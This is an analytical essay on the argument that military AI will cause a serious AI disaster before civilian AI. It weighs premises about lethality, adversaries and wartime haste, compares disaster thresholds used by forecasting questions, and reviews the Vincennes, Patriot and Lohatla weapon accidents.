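# The argument that military AI will cause serious harm before civilian AI

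## The argument, its premises and the systems it concerns

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, steer drones, shoot down missiles, plan supplies and draft reports. Some people expect these uses to cause a serious AI disaster before AI in hospitals, banks, power grids or cars does. A serious AI disaster is a single event, or a closely linked chain of events, in which an AI system's output was a necessary cause of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

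No standard text sets out the whole argument. People assemble it from separate works on weapons safety, military technology and catastrophic risk, most of which do not predict that military AI will cause serious harm first. The argument has three premises and a conclusion, and each is open to an objection.

| Step of the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. Military systems are lethal by design. | Human judgment rules put a person between the software and the weapon. |
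| 2. They operate against adversaries who want them to fail. | Militaries test weapons before fielding them and harden them against attack. |
| 3. War hurries them into use. | Armed forces buy slowly, and many early uses are far from the battlefield. |
| 4. So an error in a military system is likelier than an error elsewhere to be the first to kill many people. | Armed forces may record the deaths as ordinary casualties of war, and nobody would then count the event as an AI disaster. |

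### The kinds of system

"Military AI" covers systems that have little in common. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort them by task and warn that a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. Four kinds matter most for the forecast.

The oldest of these systems are automatic air defences, guns and missiles that detect an incoming rocket, missile or aircraft and can fire without waiting for approval, because the target arrives faster than a person can react. More than 30 countries had acquired systems with such a mode by 2016, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Many of these systems follow rules that engineers wrote by hand, and some people would not call them AI at all. They guard bases and vehicles whose crews can physically disable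 them. They target objects, never individual people, but those objects include aircraft with people aboard, and past air-defence accidents supply some of the best evidence on how these systems come to fire on the wrong aircraft.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Air defence systems in automatic mode fit this definition, but the term more often brings to mind weapons that search for targets. Scharre compares two that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew must already know roughly where the radar is. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives on a radar it finds there, even if its operators didn't know about that radar. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence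 as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without an operator's involvement, and a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya on its own.

Decision support systems gather and analyse data and recommend targets or actions to people, who then decide. Early versions, in the 1970s, relied on decision trees that experts built by hand, while current ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir. It merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media, identifies vehicles and structures in the images, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. The Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting platform,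 is also a Palantir decision support system. Because these systems do not fire weapons themselves, a bad recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it.

Some of this software now includes general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, which draft briefings and answer questions about the data in plain English. Of the four types of system, they are the least directly involved in firing weapons, but a fluent summary can leave out a doubt that was in the raw intelligence. They also make it harder to separate military from civilian AI, a distinction the forecast depends on, because the same model may serve an army's analysts and a company's customers.

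### In, on and out of the loop

The harm an error does depends partly on how soon a person can stop it. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on by itself while someone watches and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, nobody can observe it and step in before it finishes. Scharre warns that a supervisor may have only the illusion of control, like a passenger who has not been watching the road but could grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic.

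Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system can do before someone corrects it. For a weapon, this grows with the size of the warhead, the number of rounds, the range, the speed of engagements and the delay before correction. A Harpy with a faulty seeker can hit only one wrong radar, but a drone with the same seeker and several missiles could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out, unless a person had to approve each shot. That person may well fail to prevent the first mistake, and is there mainly to prevent later ones.

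A human operator can sometimes stop a system's error from causing harm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov's doubt came from his general idea of how a nuclear war would start, not from the warning system.

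Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, expects few operators to be able to check an AI system's output against other information. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, argues that people who get all their data from the machine are not an independent check on it. Automation bias makes checking harder still. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as over-reliance on an automated system, which can persist even when other information contradicts the output. Decision support has a human in the loop by definition, so the fact that a person approved a strike is little evidence that they checked the output properly. That also depends on how long they had to decide and what other information they could see.

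### Who holds which part

Scharre gives the fullest account of lethality, but he compares an autonomous weapon with a similar weapon that waits for approval, not with civilian software. Part of his account also applies to civilian software. Identical copies of a program share its flaws, so a whole fleet of weapons or driverless taxis can fail in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers would be unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. But harm is a weapon's normal output, so misidentifying a target is enough to kill someone.

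*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, answers that the common fears overlook that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process for applying force. On that view, the problems people fear pose a low risk of civilian deaths and fire on friendly troops. This answer is fair for a weapon whose targets people have checked by other means. It is weaker when software also supplies the intelligence and the target list, because the surrounding process then also depends on machines. Rules such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which requires human judgment over the use of force, are part of the same defence.

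Kyle Bogosian, a former artillery soldier, defended autonomous weapons in a forum post after more than 100 experts had asked the UN for a ban in 2017. Bogosian argues that soldiers already kill by procedure. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew shoots, but no one person weighs the decision to kill. Bogosian concludes that a machine would remove less moral judgment than critics suppose. That may be right, but the fire direction centre's check also guards against error, and a faster system might skip it.

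The premise about adversaries has firmer support. Scharre observes that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, whereas an armed force faces opponents who want its systems to fail. They can break into the software, feed it false data, or learn how it behaves and exploit that. Danzig points out that companies can test self-driving cars on the public roads where the cars will work, but an army cannot rehearse against tactics its enemy is saving for battle. Bogosian replies that military equipment is generally better hardened than civilian equipment, and that safety requirements will be strictest for machines designed to kill. The post offers no test results for either claim. A better reply is that civilian systems have opponents too. Scharre's examples include automated trading programs that compete with one another, and two hackers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely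 take over the steering and brakes of certain cars.

The premise that militaries are in a hurry comes from writing on military speed. CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) describes armed forces racing to build more autonomous drones, missiles and cyberweapons so that they can react faster. *Innovation and Autonomy in the Future Fight* (March 2026), from West Point's Modern War Journal, treats the change as something that has already happened and is shortening the time for decisions in combat. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) adds that rivals soon copy a new technology, and that their safety standards are likely to be lower and less well funded.

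Maas and colleagues argue that every military technology meets operational, organisational and cultural barriers, and that technology companies and armed forces develop and specify systems in ways that fit together badly. They expected these obstacles to slow many militaries for about a decade, with much of the early use in areas such as logistics and maintenance. However, systems that are acquired slowly can still be unsafe. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents partly to flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. Civilian organisations can be hasty too. *AI Accidents*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that governments, businesses and militaries are all preparing to put fragile AI into critical systems.

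None of these writers concludes that military AI will cause serious harm before civilian AI. Danzig predicts that the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates "on a number of occasions", but he does not compare this with civilian failures. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers list accidental exchanges of fire caused by AI-enabled command systems alongside AI-assisted biological weapons and financial meltdowns, but they do not say which will come first. Their only prediction about origin is that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to start in China, because of its haste, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents.

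The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, has put a stronger case to people who worry about catastrophic risk. Its co-founder Anthony Aguirre estimated the cost of an attack by swarms of small drones that hunt people. If each drone cost $100, half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The drones would be working as their owner intended, so the example supports the premise about lethality but is little evidence about error.

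Maas and colleagues, who report this estimate, doubt that swarms are a global catastrophic risk in the near term. A nuclear bomb is roughly competitive with a swarm on price, and a 2019 industry forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following decade. That forecast looks dated given the drone-dominated battlefields that Modern War Journal describes. More importantly, their threshold is a million deaths across several regions of the world, 20,000 times the 50 deaths that make a serious AI disaster, so a swarm could kill 500 people and cause such a disaster without contradicting their conclusion.

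They worry more about nuclear weapons. States could use AI directly in launch decisions, though few seem to want that. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide, flood a crisis with false information, or help an attacker break into command networks. It could fail in a power grid or intelligence system that nuclear command depends on, and its wider military use could upset the balance between rivals. Garcia (2025), in *AI in military decision-making*, likewise calls AI in nuclear command the most serious long-term risk. Both works are much more relevant to how bad a military disaster could be than to whether it would come before a civilian one.

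### Three claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that military AI is more dangerous per use than civilian AI, that it will cause serious harm first, and that the public will recognise its harm first. The premises about lethality and adversaries support the first claim, but the other two need further facts.

To get from danger per use to doing harm first, one needs exposure: how often people use a system where an error could do serious harm. Write *p* for the chance that one such use causes a disaster and *n* for the number of such uses in a year. While *p* is small, the expected number of disasters a year is *p* × *n*. Military AI is the likelier source of the first one only if

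*p*(military) × *n*(military) > *p*(civilian) × *n*(civilian).

If a military use were a thousand times as dangerous as a civilian one, but civilian uses were ten thousand times as common, civilian AI would cause ten times as many disasters. But war can quickly increase the number of military uses. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on its own side each time it encounters friendly forces. In a campaign with millions of such encounters, the expected errors would run into the hundreds. Haste raises both the chance of error and the number of uses. Both Scharre and Danzig doubt that anyone can estimate such small chances reliably.

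Which kind of disaster is recognised first also depends on the share of each that investigators trace to an AI system and make public. If military disasters were twice as common as civilian ones, but outsiders identified one in ten military cases and one in two civilian cases, the first recognised disaster would more likely be civilian. Bogosian, arguing that someone would still answer for a machine's errors, remarks that when a military mistake kills innocent people, the blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were wrong. In the same way, an inquiry could end by naming an officer and a faulty procedure without ever establishing what the software had recommended. The February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is the case most directly relevant to this claim.

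## Deciding what would count as the first serious AI disaster

People can agree on every fact about a strike or a crash and still disagree about whether it was a serious AI disaster. The working definition sets the threshold at 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, with AI as a necessary cause, but leaves open which software counts as AI and whether to include harm that a commander intended. Forecasters face the same choices when they write questions that someone must later score, and their answers differ enough to change whether military or civilian AI would count as causing the first disaster.

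### How much harm, and over how long

The thresholds in use run from one death to many millions. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, classes an event that causes a single death as a "serious AI incident". It sets no death toll for an "AI disaster", which it defines as a serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. By that test, a missile that kills 60 people could be a disaster in a small town but not in a capital. In a war zone, the community may already have lost its capacity to cope before the missile hit. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, set the threshold for catastrophe at more than one million deaths or $100 billion. No ordinary strike or crash comes near a million deaths, so records of past ones would be little help in forecasting such a catastrophe.

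California's lawmakers settled near the bottom of this range. An early draft of Senate Bill 53, on the most advanced AI models, covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lowers the threshold to more than 50. The working definition takes its figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, the public and people with strong forecasting records. A single bomb or building collapse can kill 50 people, though almost no car crash does.

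Questions on two forecasting sites set different thresholds for an AI disaster. Metaculus, which pools people's predictions, has two questions on AI malfunctions before 2032, one with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion and the other with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. Another Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), counts only money. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* treats each death as $10 million of damage, so 100 deaths would meet the $1 billion threshold.

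Dividing the money by the deaths shows how heavily each threshold weighs one against the other.

| Threshold | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritizing risks from AI* | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, lower question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 (also counts serious injuries) | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
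| Metaculus, higher question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

At $2 billion per death, a failure that only costs money has to be enormous to count. An AI fault that froze payment systems and cost $5 billion would be five times the lower Metaculus threshold but fall far short of the working definition. The working definition therefore favours counting military harm, since weapons mostly kill people while banking software mostly loses money. Civilian AI could still meet it, and the institute's forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, with military systems next. Readers who find the definition unfair can lower the dollar figure to $1 billion and repeat the comparison.

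The next choice is whether the harm has to happen all at once. The Manifold question on 100 deaths counts only a single event. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* at least a million deaths adds up deaths from incidents involving different systems over 365 days. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* falls in between, counting deaths over months if the same glitch causes them.

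If deaths are counted as a running total, the domain that uses AI more is likely to reach the threshold first. With enough car journeys or medical scans, AI will eventually be involved in 50 deaths even if it is safer than the people it replaced. The creator of Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* agreed in December 2025 that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count even if the fleet was statistically safer than human drivers. Military errors can add up in the same way if drones kill the wrong two or three people at a time. A total is a good measure of overall harm, but it may pass 50 on a day when nothing unusual happened. As a compromise, the working definition groups deaths that form a "closely linked chain". Eighty deaths from one faulty update would count together, for example, because one correction would have prevented the later ones.

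### Which software counts

If older automation counts as AI, the first serious disaster may already have happened, and the forecast would become an argument about history. Air-defence systems running on hand-written rules have fired on the wrong aircraft, and automated controls have played a part in civilian crashes. One reason to include these systems is that a crew deciding whether to trust an automatic missile battery faces much the same problem whether engineers wrote its rules or the software learned them. The reasons to exclude them are that the forecast concerns a technology that is now spreading, and that learned software can fail in ways nobody could find by reading its rules.

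Some definitions are much narrower. SB 53 applies only to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, which would exclude the small image recogniser on a typical drone. The Manifold market requires a "sufficiently advanced" model and rules out ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition, but it lists a strike by AI-led military hardware as a qualifying example. A drone's target recogniser is arguably as narrow as a speech recogniser, so the market's creator might have to decide afterwards whether it was advanced enough.

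For this forecast, a system counts as AI if the output that caused the harm came from a model of any size that had learned from data. A missile battery with a learned classifier and hand-written firing rules would count if it shot down an airliner that the classifier had mistaken for a bomber. Older automation doesn't count, but it is still useful evidence about how crews and machines fail together.

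### How large a part the AI must play

If AI had to be the only cause, almost no disaster would count as an AI disaster, because almost all disasters have more than one cause. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lists human error, coding errors, jamming and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, and several of these could easily combine in one accident.

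A much looser test counts any harm to which AI contributed. Perset and Aranda include harm to which AI "directly or indirectly" leads, and SB 53's test is whether a model would "materially contribute". Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that an attack use language models "in some important way". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary of draft EU guidance, an AI output can count even when it does harm through a human decision, as when a wrong reading of a medical scan leads to the wrong treatment. A broad test suits regulators, who want to hear about faults early, but it is too broad for the forecast. If an air force uses AI for maintenance, weather and intelligence, nearly every strike could count.

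Several Manifold questions require AI to be the "primary" or "main" cause, which means ranking the causes. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, copied from the website of the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, ranks them by legal or moral fault. An engineer who works with an AI system known to make mistakes, then reviews and signs off a design, is responsible for any failure. Applied to war, this rule would make officers responsible for every target they approve, so decision support systems could hardly ever count as the main cause of a disaster. The same rule would excuse medical software whenever a doctor signed the prescription.

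*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) handles the doctor's case better, classing it as overreliance, an indirect link between the AI and the harm, but still recording it as an AI incident. An officer can likewise deserve blame for approving a target that nobody would have proposed without the software.

The working definition therefore uses the counterfactual test, under which harm counts only if it would not have happened without the AI system. Manifold applies a version of this test to war. A strike that the system's operators did not intend counts if it would not have happened under manual direction.

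Whether software was a necessary cause of a strike depends on what would have replaced it. Suppose an outdated list shows a clinic as a barracks, and the software and a human analyst both rely on it. If the analyst would have chosen the clinic anyway, the software was not a necessary cause. But if the analyst can review 10 buildings a day, the software reviews 1,000, and the clinic is number 600, nobody would have reached the clinic for two months without the software. The software was no less accurate than the analyst, but its speed made it a necessary cause of that day's strike. This case should count, because speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want such software. Anyone applying the test should still state the alternative, and the natural one is the same campaign with human staff doing the software's job.

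The Metaculus malfunction questions would probably not cover the clinic case, since the software did what its makers designed it to do. They also exclude disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system, so they could exclude a disaster caused by an army that gave its officers 20 seconds to check each target.

Some questions also require public proof. The MIT question on Manifold requires an official report, or an article from a major news organisation, that names AI as a primary cause. The Metaculus question by dschwarz and will_aldred required an infrastructure disaster to be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack. Both therefore measure which disaster people recognise first, which may not be the first to happen.

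### Harm that someone intended or accepted

Read literally, the working definition could include a drone attack that killed 60 enemy soldiers as its crew intended. The MIT question on Manifold allows for this, since it counts deaths "accidental or deliberate". One trader linked to a news story about AI weapons in Ukraine and then bet on yes, reasoning that such weapons would probably kill more than 1,000 people within ten years. Manifold's question on a million deaths, however, excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool, and gives war as the example. It also excludes incidents whose operators knew the risks and ignored them, which would remove many hurried wartime deployments.

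The argument for expecting a military disaster first is about error, so intended killing should not count in either domain. If an army's successful attack is excluded, a terrorist's successful use of a chatbot to make a weapon must be too. SB 53 covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons but exempts lawful activity of the federal government. That difference may make sense in a law regulating AI companies, but it would bias a comparison between the military and civilian domains.

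Mistaken targets are harder to classify. The Pentagon policy defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. An officer who approves a strike on a clinic, believing it to be a barracks, intends to hit that building but not to hit a clinic, so whether the strike was unintended depends on how the target is described. The term "false engagement" avoids this problem because it covers any attack that the operator would not have made if correctly informed, including the strike on the clinic.

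The same idea applies to civilian deaths that a commander accepts in advance. Suppose software predicts that a strike will kill 20 civilians, the commander approves it, and 65 die. If the commander would have cancelled the strike had the software predicted 65, the strike was a false engagement and all 65 deaths count; otherwise, none do. A written limit on expected civilian deaths would be good evidence of what the commander would have done. Under this rule, the more civilian deaths a force is willing to accept, the fewer errors it will appear to make. Accepted deaths therefore need a separate count, even though they do not decide whether the first disaster is military or civilian.

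### Cases that fall in both domains

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe software that would plan and carry out cyber operations on its own. They found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous version. However, they expect states to field such agents before testing is complete and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water. Most of the victims of these military agents would be civilians.

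The best rule classifies cases by use, so a case is military if armed forces, or contractors acting for them, were using the system in a military operation. This fits the premises about lethality, adversaries and haste, which all concern the conditions in which armed forces use software. The same language model can therefore fall in either domain, depending on whether a military headquarters or a bank is using it. Software used to diagnose soldiers' families at an army hospital would be civilian. Classifying cases by victim does not work, because a missile strike on a bus would then be a civilian AI disaster. Classifying them by maker would put Palantir's Maven Smart System in the civilian domain.

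### Four invented cases

Suppose the following events happen in a single year, before any other serious AI disaster.

In February, a decision support system recommends a building as an enemy command post. An officer approves the strike, which kills 60 civilians sheltering inside. Planners working without the software would not have chosen the building. In May, a company sends its driverless cars an update that introduces a fault, and the resulting crashes kill 80 people over nine days, no more than four in any one crash.

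In one hypothetical year, an autonomous drone sent to destroy army trucks hits a bus in August and kills 52 people. A crew watching the video would have recognised the bus. In November, a military cyber agent spreads from an enemy headquarters, where human hackers would have stopped, into a civilian hospital network. It shuts the network down, and 140 patients die.

Definition A is the working definition, including the rules above on software and intent. Definition B adds Carlini's rule that if a person signs off, the fault is theirs. Definition C keeps that rule and also requires 100 deaths in a single event, as Manifold does.

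| Invented case | A: working definition | B: human sign-off excludes | C: as B, with 100 deaths in a single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: approved target, 60 dead | Counts | Excluded: officer approved it | Excluded |
| May: car update, 80 dead | Counts | Counts | Excluded: separate crashes |
| August: drone hits bus, 52 dead | Counts | Counts | Excluded: too few deaths |
| November: cyber agent, 140 dead | Counts | Counts | Counts |
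| **First disaster** | **February, military** | **May, civilian** | **November, military** |

Small changes to B or C would change the answer again. If B required a single event but kept the threshold at 50, the August drone strike would come first and the answer would be military. If C assigned cases by victim, the hospital shutdown would make the answer civilian.

### Why the definition has to come first

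At the end of that year, forecasters could choose the definition that fit their prediction, A for a military disaster or B for a civilian one, and give respectable reasons for it. Neither forecast could then be wrong. The definition also determines what investigators look for. Under A, they need to find out what planners would have done without the software, while under B they can stop once they find the officer's signature.

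This problem has come up in real questions. The MIT question required one incident or a clearly linked chain, until its creator commented that deaths caused by a car fleet over time would also count. That broadened the terms for people who had already bet based on the written rule.

The Forecasting Research Institute faced a similar case and kept to the wording of its survey question. The question asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count because the models had already been released.

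Vague definitions also make forecasts hard to compare. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) published its estimates of precursors to existential risk with forecasters' comments. One forecaster assumed that AI-powered wars count when estimating the chance that AI would cause a million deaths, while another was not sure whether they did. Averaging their numbers could mix answers to different questions.

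## Testing whether lethality and adversaries make errors worse

Military AI is the likelier source of the first serious AI disaster only if its errors are deadlier or more frequent than errors elsewhere. Lethality affects how much harm an error does, while adversaries mostly affect how often errors happen, though they can also make a small error larger by responding to it. The best-documented accidents involve older automation that does not count as AI for this forecast, but investigators have reconstructed some of them almost second by second.

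### From a wrong label to a death

Suppose an image recogniser mislabels one object in 1,000 wherever people use it. In a photo library, the error files a picture of a dog under cats until somebody moves it. In a hospital, it may lead to the wrong treatment, but staff often have days to notice, whereas in a weapon it can kill within seconds.

Write *e* for the chance that the software makes such an error in one use, *s* for the chance that nobody stops it in time, and *k* for the chance that the mistaken target holds at least 50 people. Leaving aside chains of smaller errors, the chance *p* that one use causes a serious AI disaster is

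*p* = *e* × *s* × *k*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the software errs once in 1,000 uses, people miss one error in ten, and one mistaken target in 50 is crowded enough. Then *p* is 1 in 500,000. Splitting *p* into these three rates makes it easier to see what lethality changes.

It clearly raises *s*, because a missile in flight leaves little time to correct a mistake. Scharre recounts a case from the Kosovo war in which the crew had just enough time. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon by its nose camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. If the crew had launched a weapon they couldn't redirect, it would have followed the wrong coordinates and destroyed the church.

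Civilian systems can be just as fast, but somebody can often halt them. After the American stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading, but as Scharre points out, nobody can impose such a pause in a war.

The effect on *k* is less clear. Most mistaken targets are vehicles, small aircraft or houses, and a strike usually has to hit an airliner, a school or a full shelter to kill 50 people. Software that controls trains or a chemical plant can also endanger hundreds of people at once. Lethality therefore makes a weapon's errors worse than those of most, but not all, civilian software.

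### Normal accidents

Some accidents have no single cause that anyone could have fixed in advance. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain them. His best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed.

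All of that took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Perrow attributes the accident to two properties of the plant. It was complex, so parts with no obvious connection affected one another in ways the operators could not see. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spread to the next with no slack in between. He argues that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their owners are. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the design, though they may still be rare.

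Scharre applies the theory to weapons. An air-defence battery combines radars, identification equipment, software, launchers and a crew, and the gap between a wrong reading and a launch may be a few seconds. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) spoke about catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a UN event in 2014. Scharre credits him with the point that an autonomous weapon that stops obeying commands can do harm without firing, by keeping its own side out of the area as an accidental minefield would.

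UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which cites Borrie's talk, adds that safeguards can themselves cause accidents. A backup introduces more parts that can interact, and people who know it is there may take more risks. On this view, adding a human supervisor to an autonomous weapon, or software to check a human, may not make an accident less likely. Learned software increases the complexity because even the people who run it don't fully understand what it has learned.

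Supporters of the rival view, high reliability theory, point to aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear plants, which have fewer accidents than their hazards would suggest. They credit constant training, attention to small failures and leaders who put safety first. UNIDIR replies that safety is only one of an armed force's goals. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link through which an operator could monitor a weapon and shut it down. The commander may also want the weapon to be hard for the enemy to predict, which tends to make it hard for its own side to predict too.

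Normal accident theory supports the forecast less than it first appears to. It predicts that accidents will happen but not how soon, and almost any system that can fail will fail if people use it for long enough. Most of the theory's standard examples are also civilian. It is mainly relevant to *s*. A plant's managers can shut down a reactor that is behaving oddly and investigate, but a crew that switches off its air defences during an attack may die.

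### What three inquiries found

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar, but the crew identified them and decided whether to fire. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis worked as designed and its data were accurate.

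The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. An operator picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and attributed it to the airliner, which was sending a civilian code. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had to adjust the equipment's range by hand to follow a moving aircraft, and may have left it set to the airfield.

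A sailor then checked the timetable and found no such flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

In the last minute, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although their own screen would have shown it climbing. The captain was watching the gunboats and relying on what people told him, and his large displays could not show altitude in real time. He turned the firing key about seven minutes after the aircraft took off, and the missiles hit it less than 40 seconds later.

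The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who thought the false reports might be explained by "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way can reject information that doesn't fit. Two senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was closing fast, had not answered warnings and had come from a military airfield.

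The Vincennes case strongly supports the lethality premise, since a crew misread a few numbers and 290 people died. It is weak evidence against automation because the machine's readings were correct. Crowe recommended that engineers consider showing on the large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The expectation of an attack was enough to mislead the crew, even though the enemy had not fooled the radar.

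In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, the automation was wrong. American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 24 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed. The crew still had to approve the launch, and they accepted the classification. Scharre cites an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for trusting the system without question.

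After that, crews kept their batteries on standby. On 2 April, one battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator brought the battery to "ready" in response. But the battery was in automatic mode, so this also allowed it to fire, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. Scharre reports that investigators never worked out why the missile locked on to the jet. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, gives a slightly different account, in which the Patriot classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile.

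The board found that batteries received too little information from other radars and that the identification equipment had already performed badly in many training exercises. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the equipment. Crews had learned to trust largely automatic software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. The crews did stop firing once they saw that something was wrong. Scharre argues that if nobody had been able to halt the Patriot, it could have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss would probably have recurred.

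In the third case, a twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla on 12 October 2007. The cause was not a software error, although the first press reports suggested a computer out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun swinging wildly and spraying hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty.

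The official account described a much shorter burst, although its details varied. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the defence minister told parliament that technicians had just finished repairing the gun and that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. The guns stood 20 metres apart in a line. Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the gun swung 90 degrees to the left and then fired eight shells in two seconds.

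A board of inquiry concluded that a mechanical link in the gun's turning mechanism had broken, and it ruled out a software fault and human negligence. The defence contractor Richard Young disputed the finding on negligence, telling Engelbrecht that the crew seemed to have been working without end-stops, which keep a gun within a safe arc and cut its power if it reaches the edge. Army Technology reported that a later inspection found broken spring pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. Identical machines can therefore share mechanical flaws as well as software flaws.

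The four errors killed 290, two, one and nine people. They are not a random sample, because inquiries concentrate on notorious accidents, but they suggest that *k* depends heavily on who happens to be at the wrong target. An error like the one that killed the Tornado's crew of two would have passed the 50-death threshold several times over if it had hit a full airliner.

### When real targets are rare

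The Patriot's record also shows how accurate software can produce a high share of false alarms when real threats are rare. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days of war. That is about 4,600 friendly flights for each engagement, which the board gave as a ratio of 4,000 to 1.

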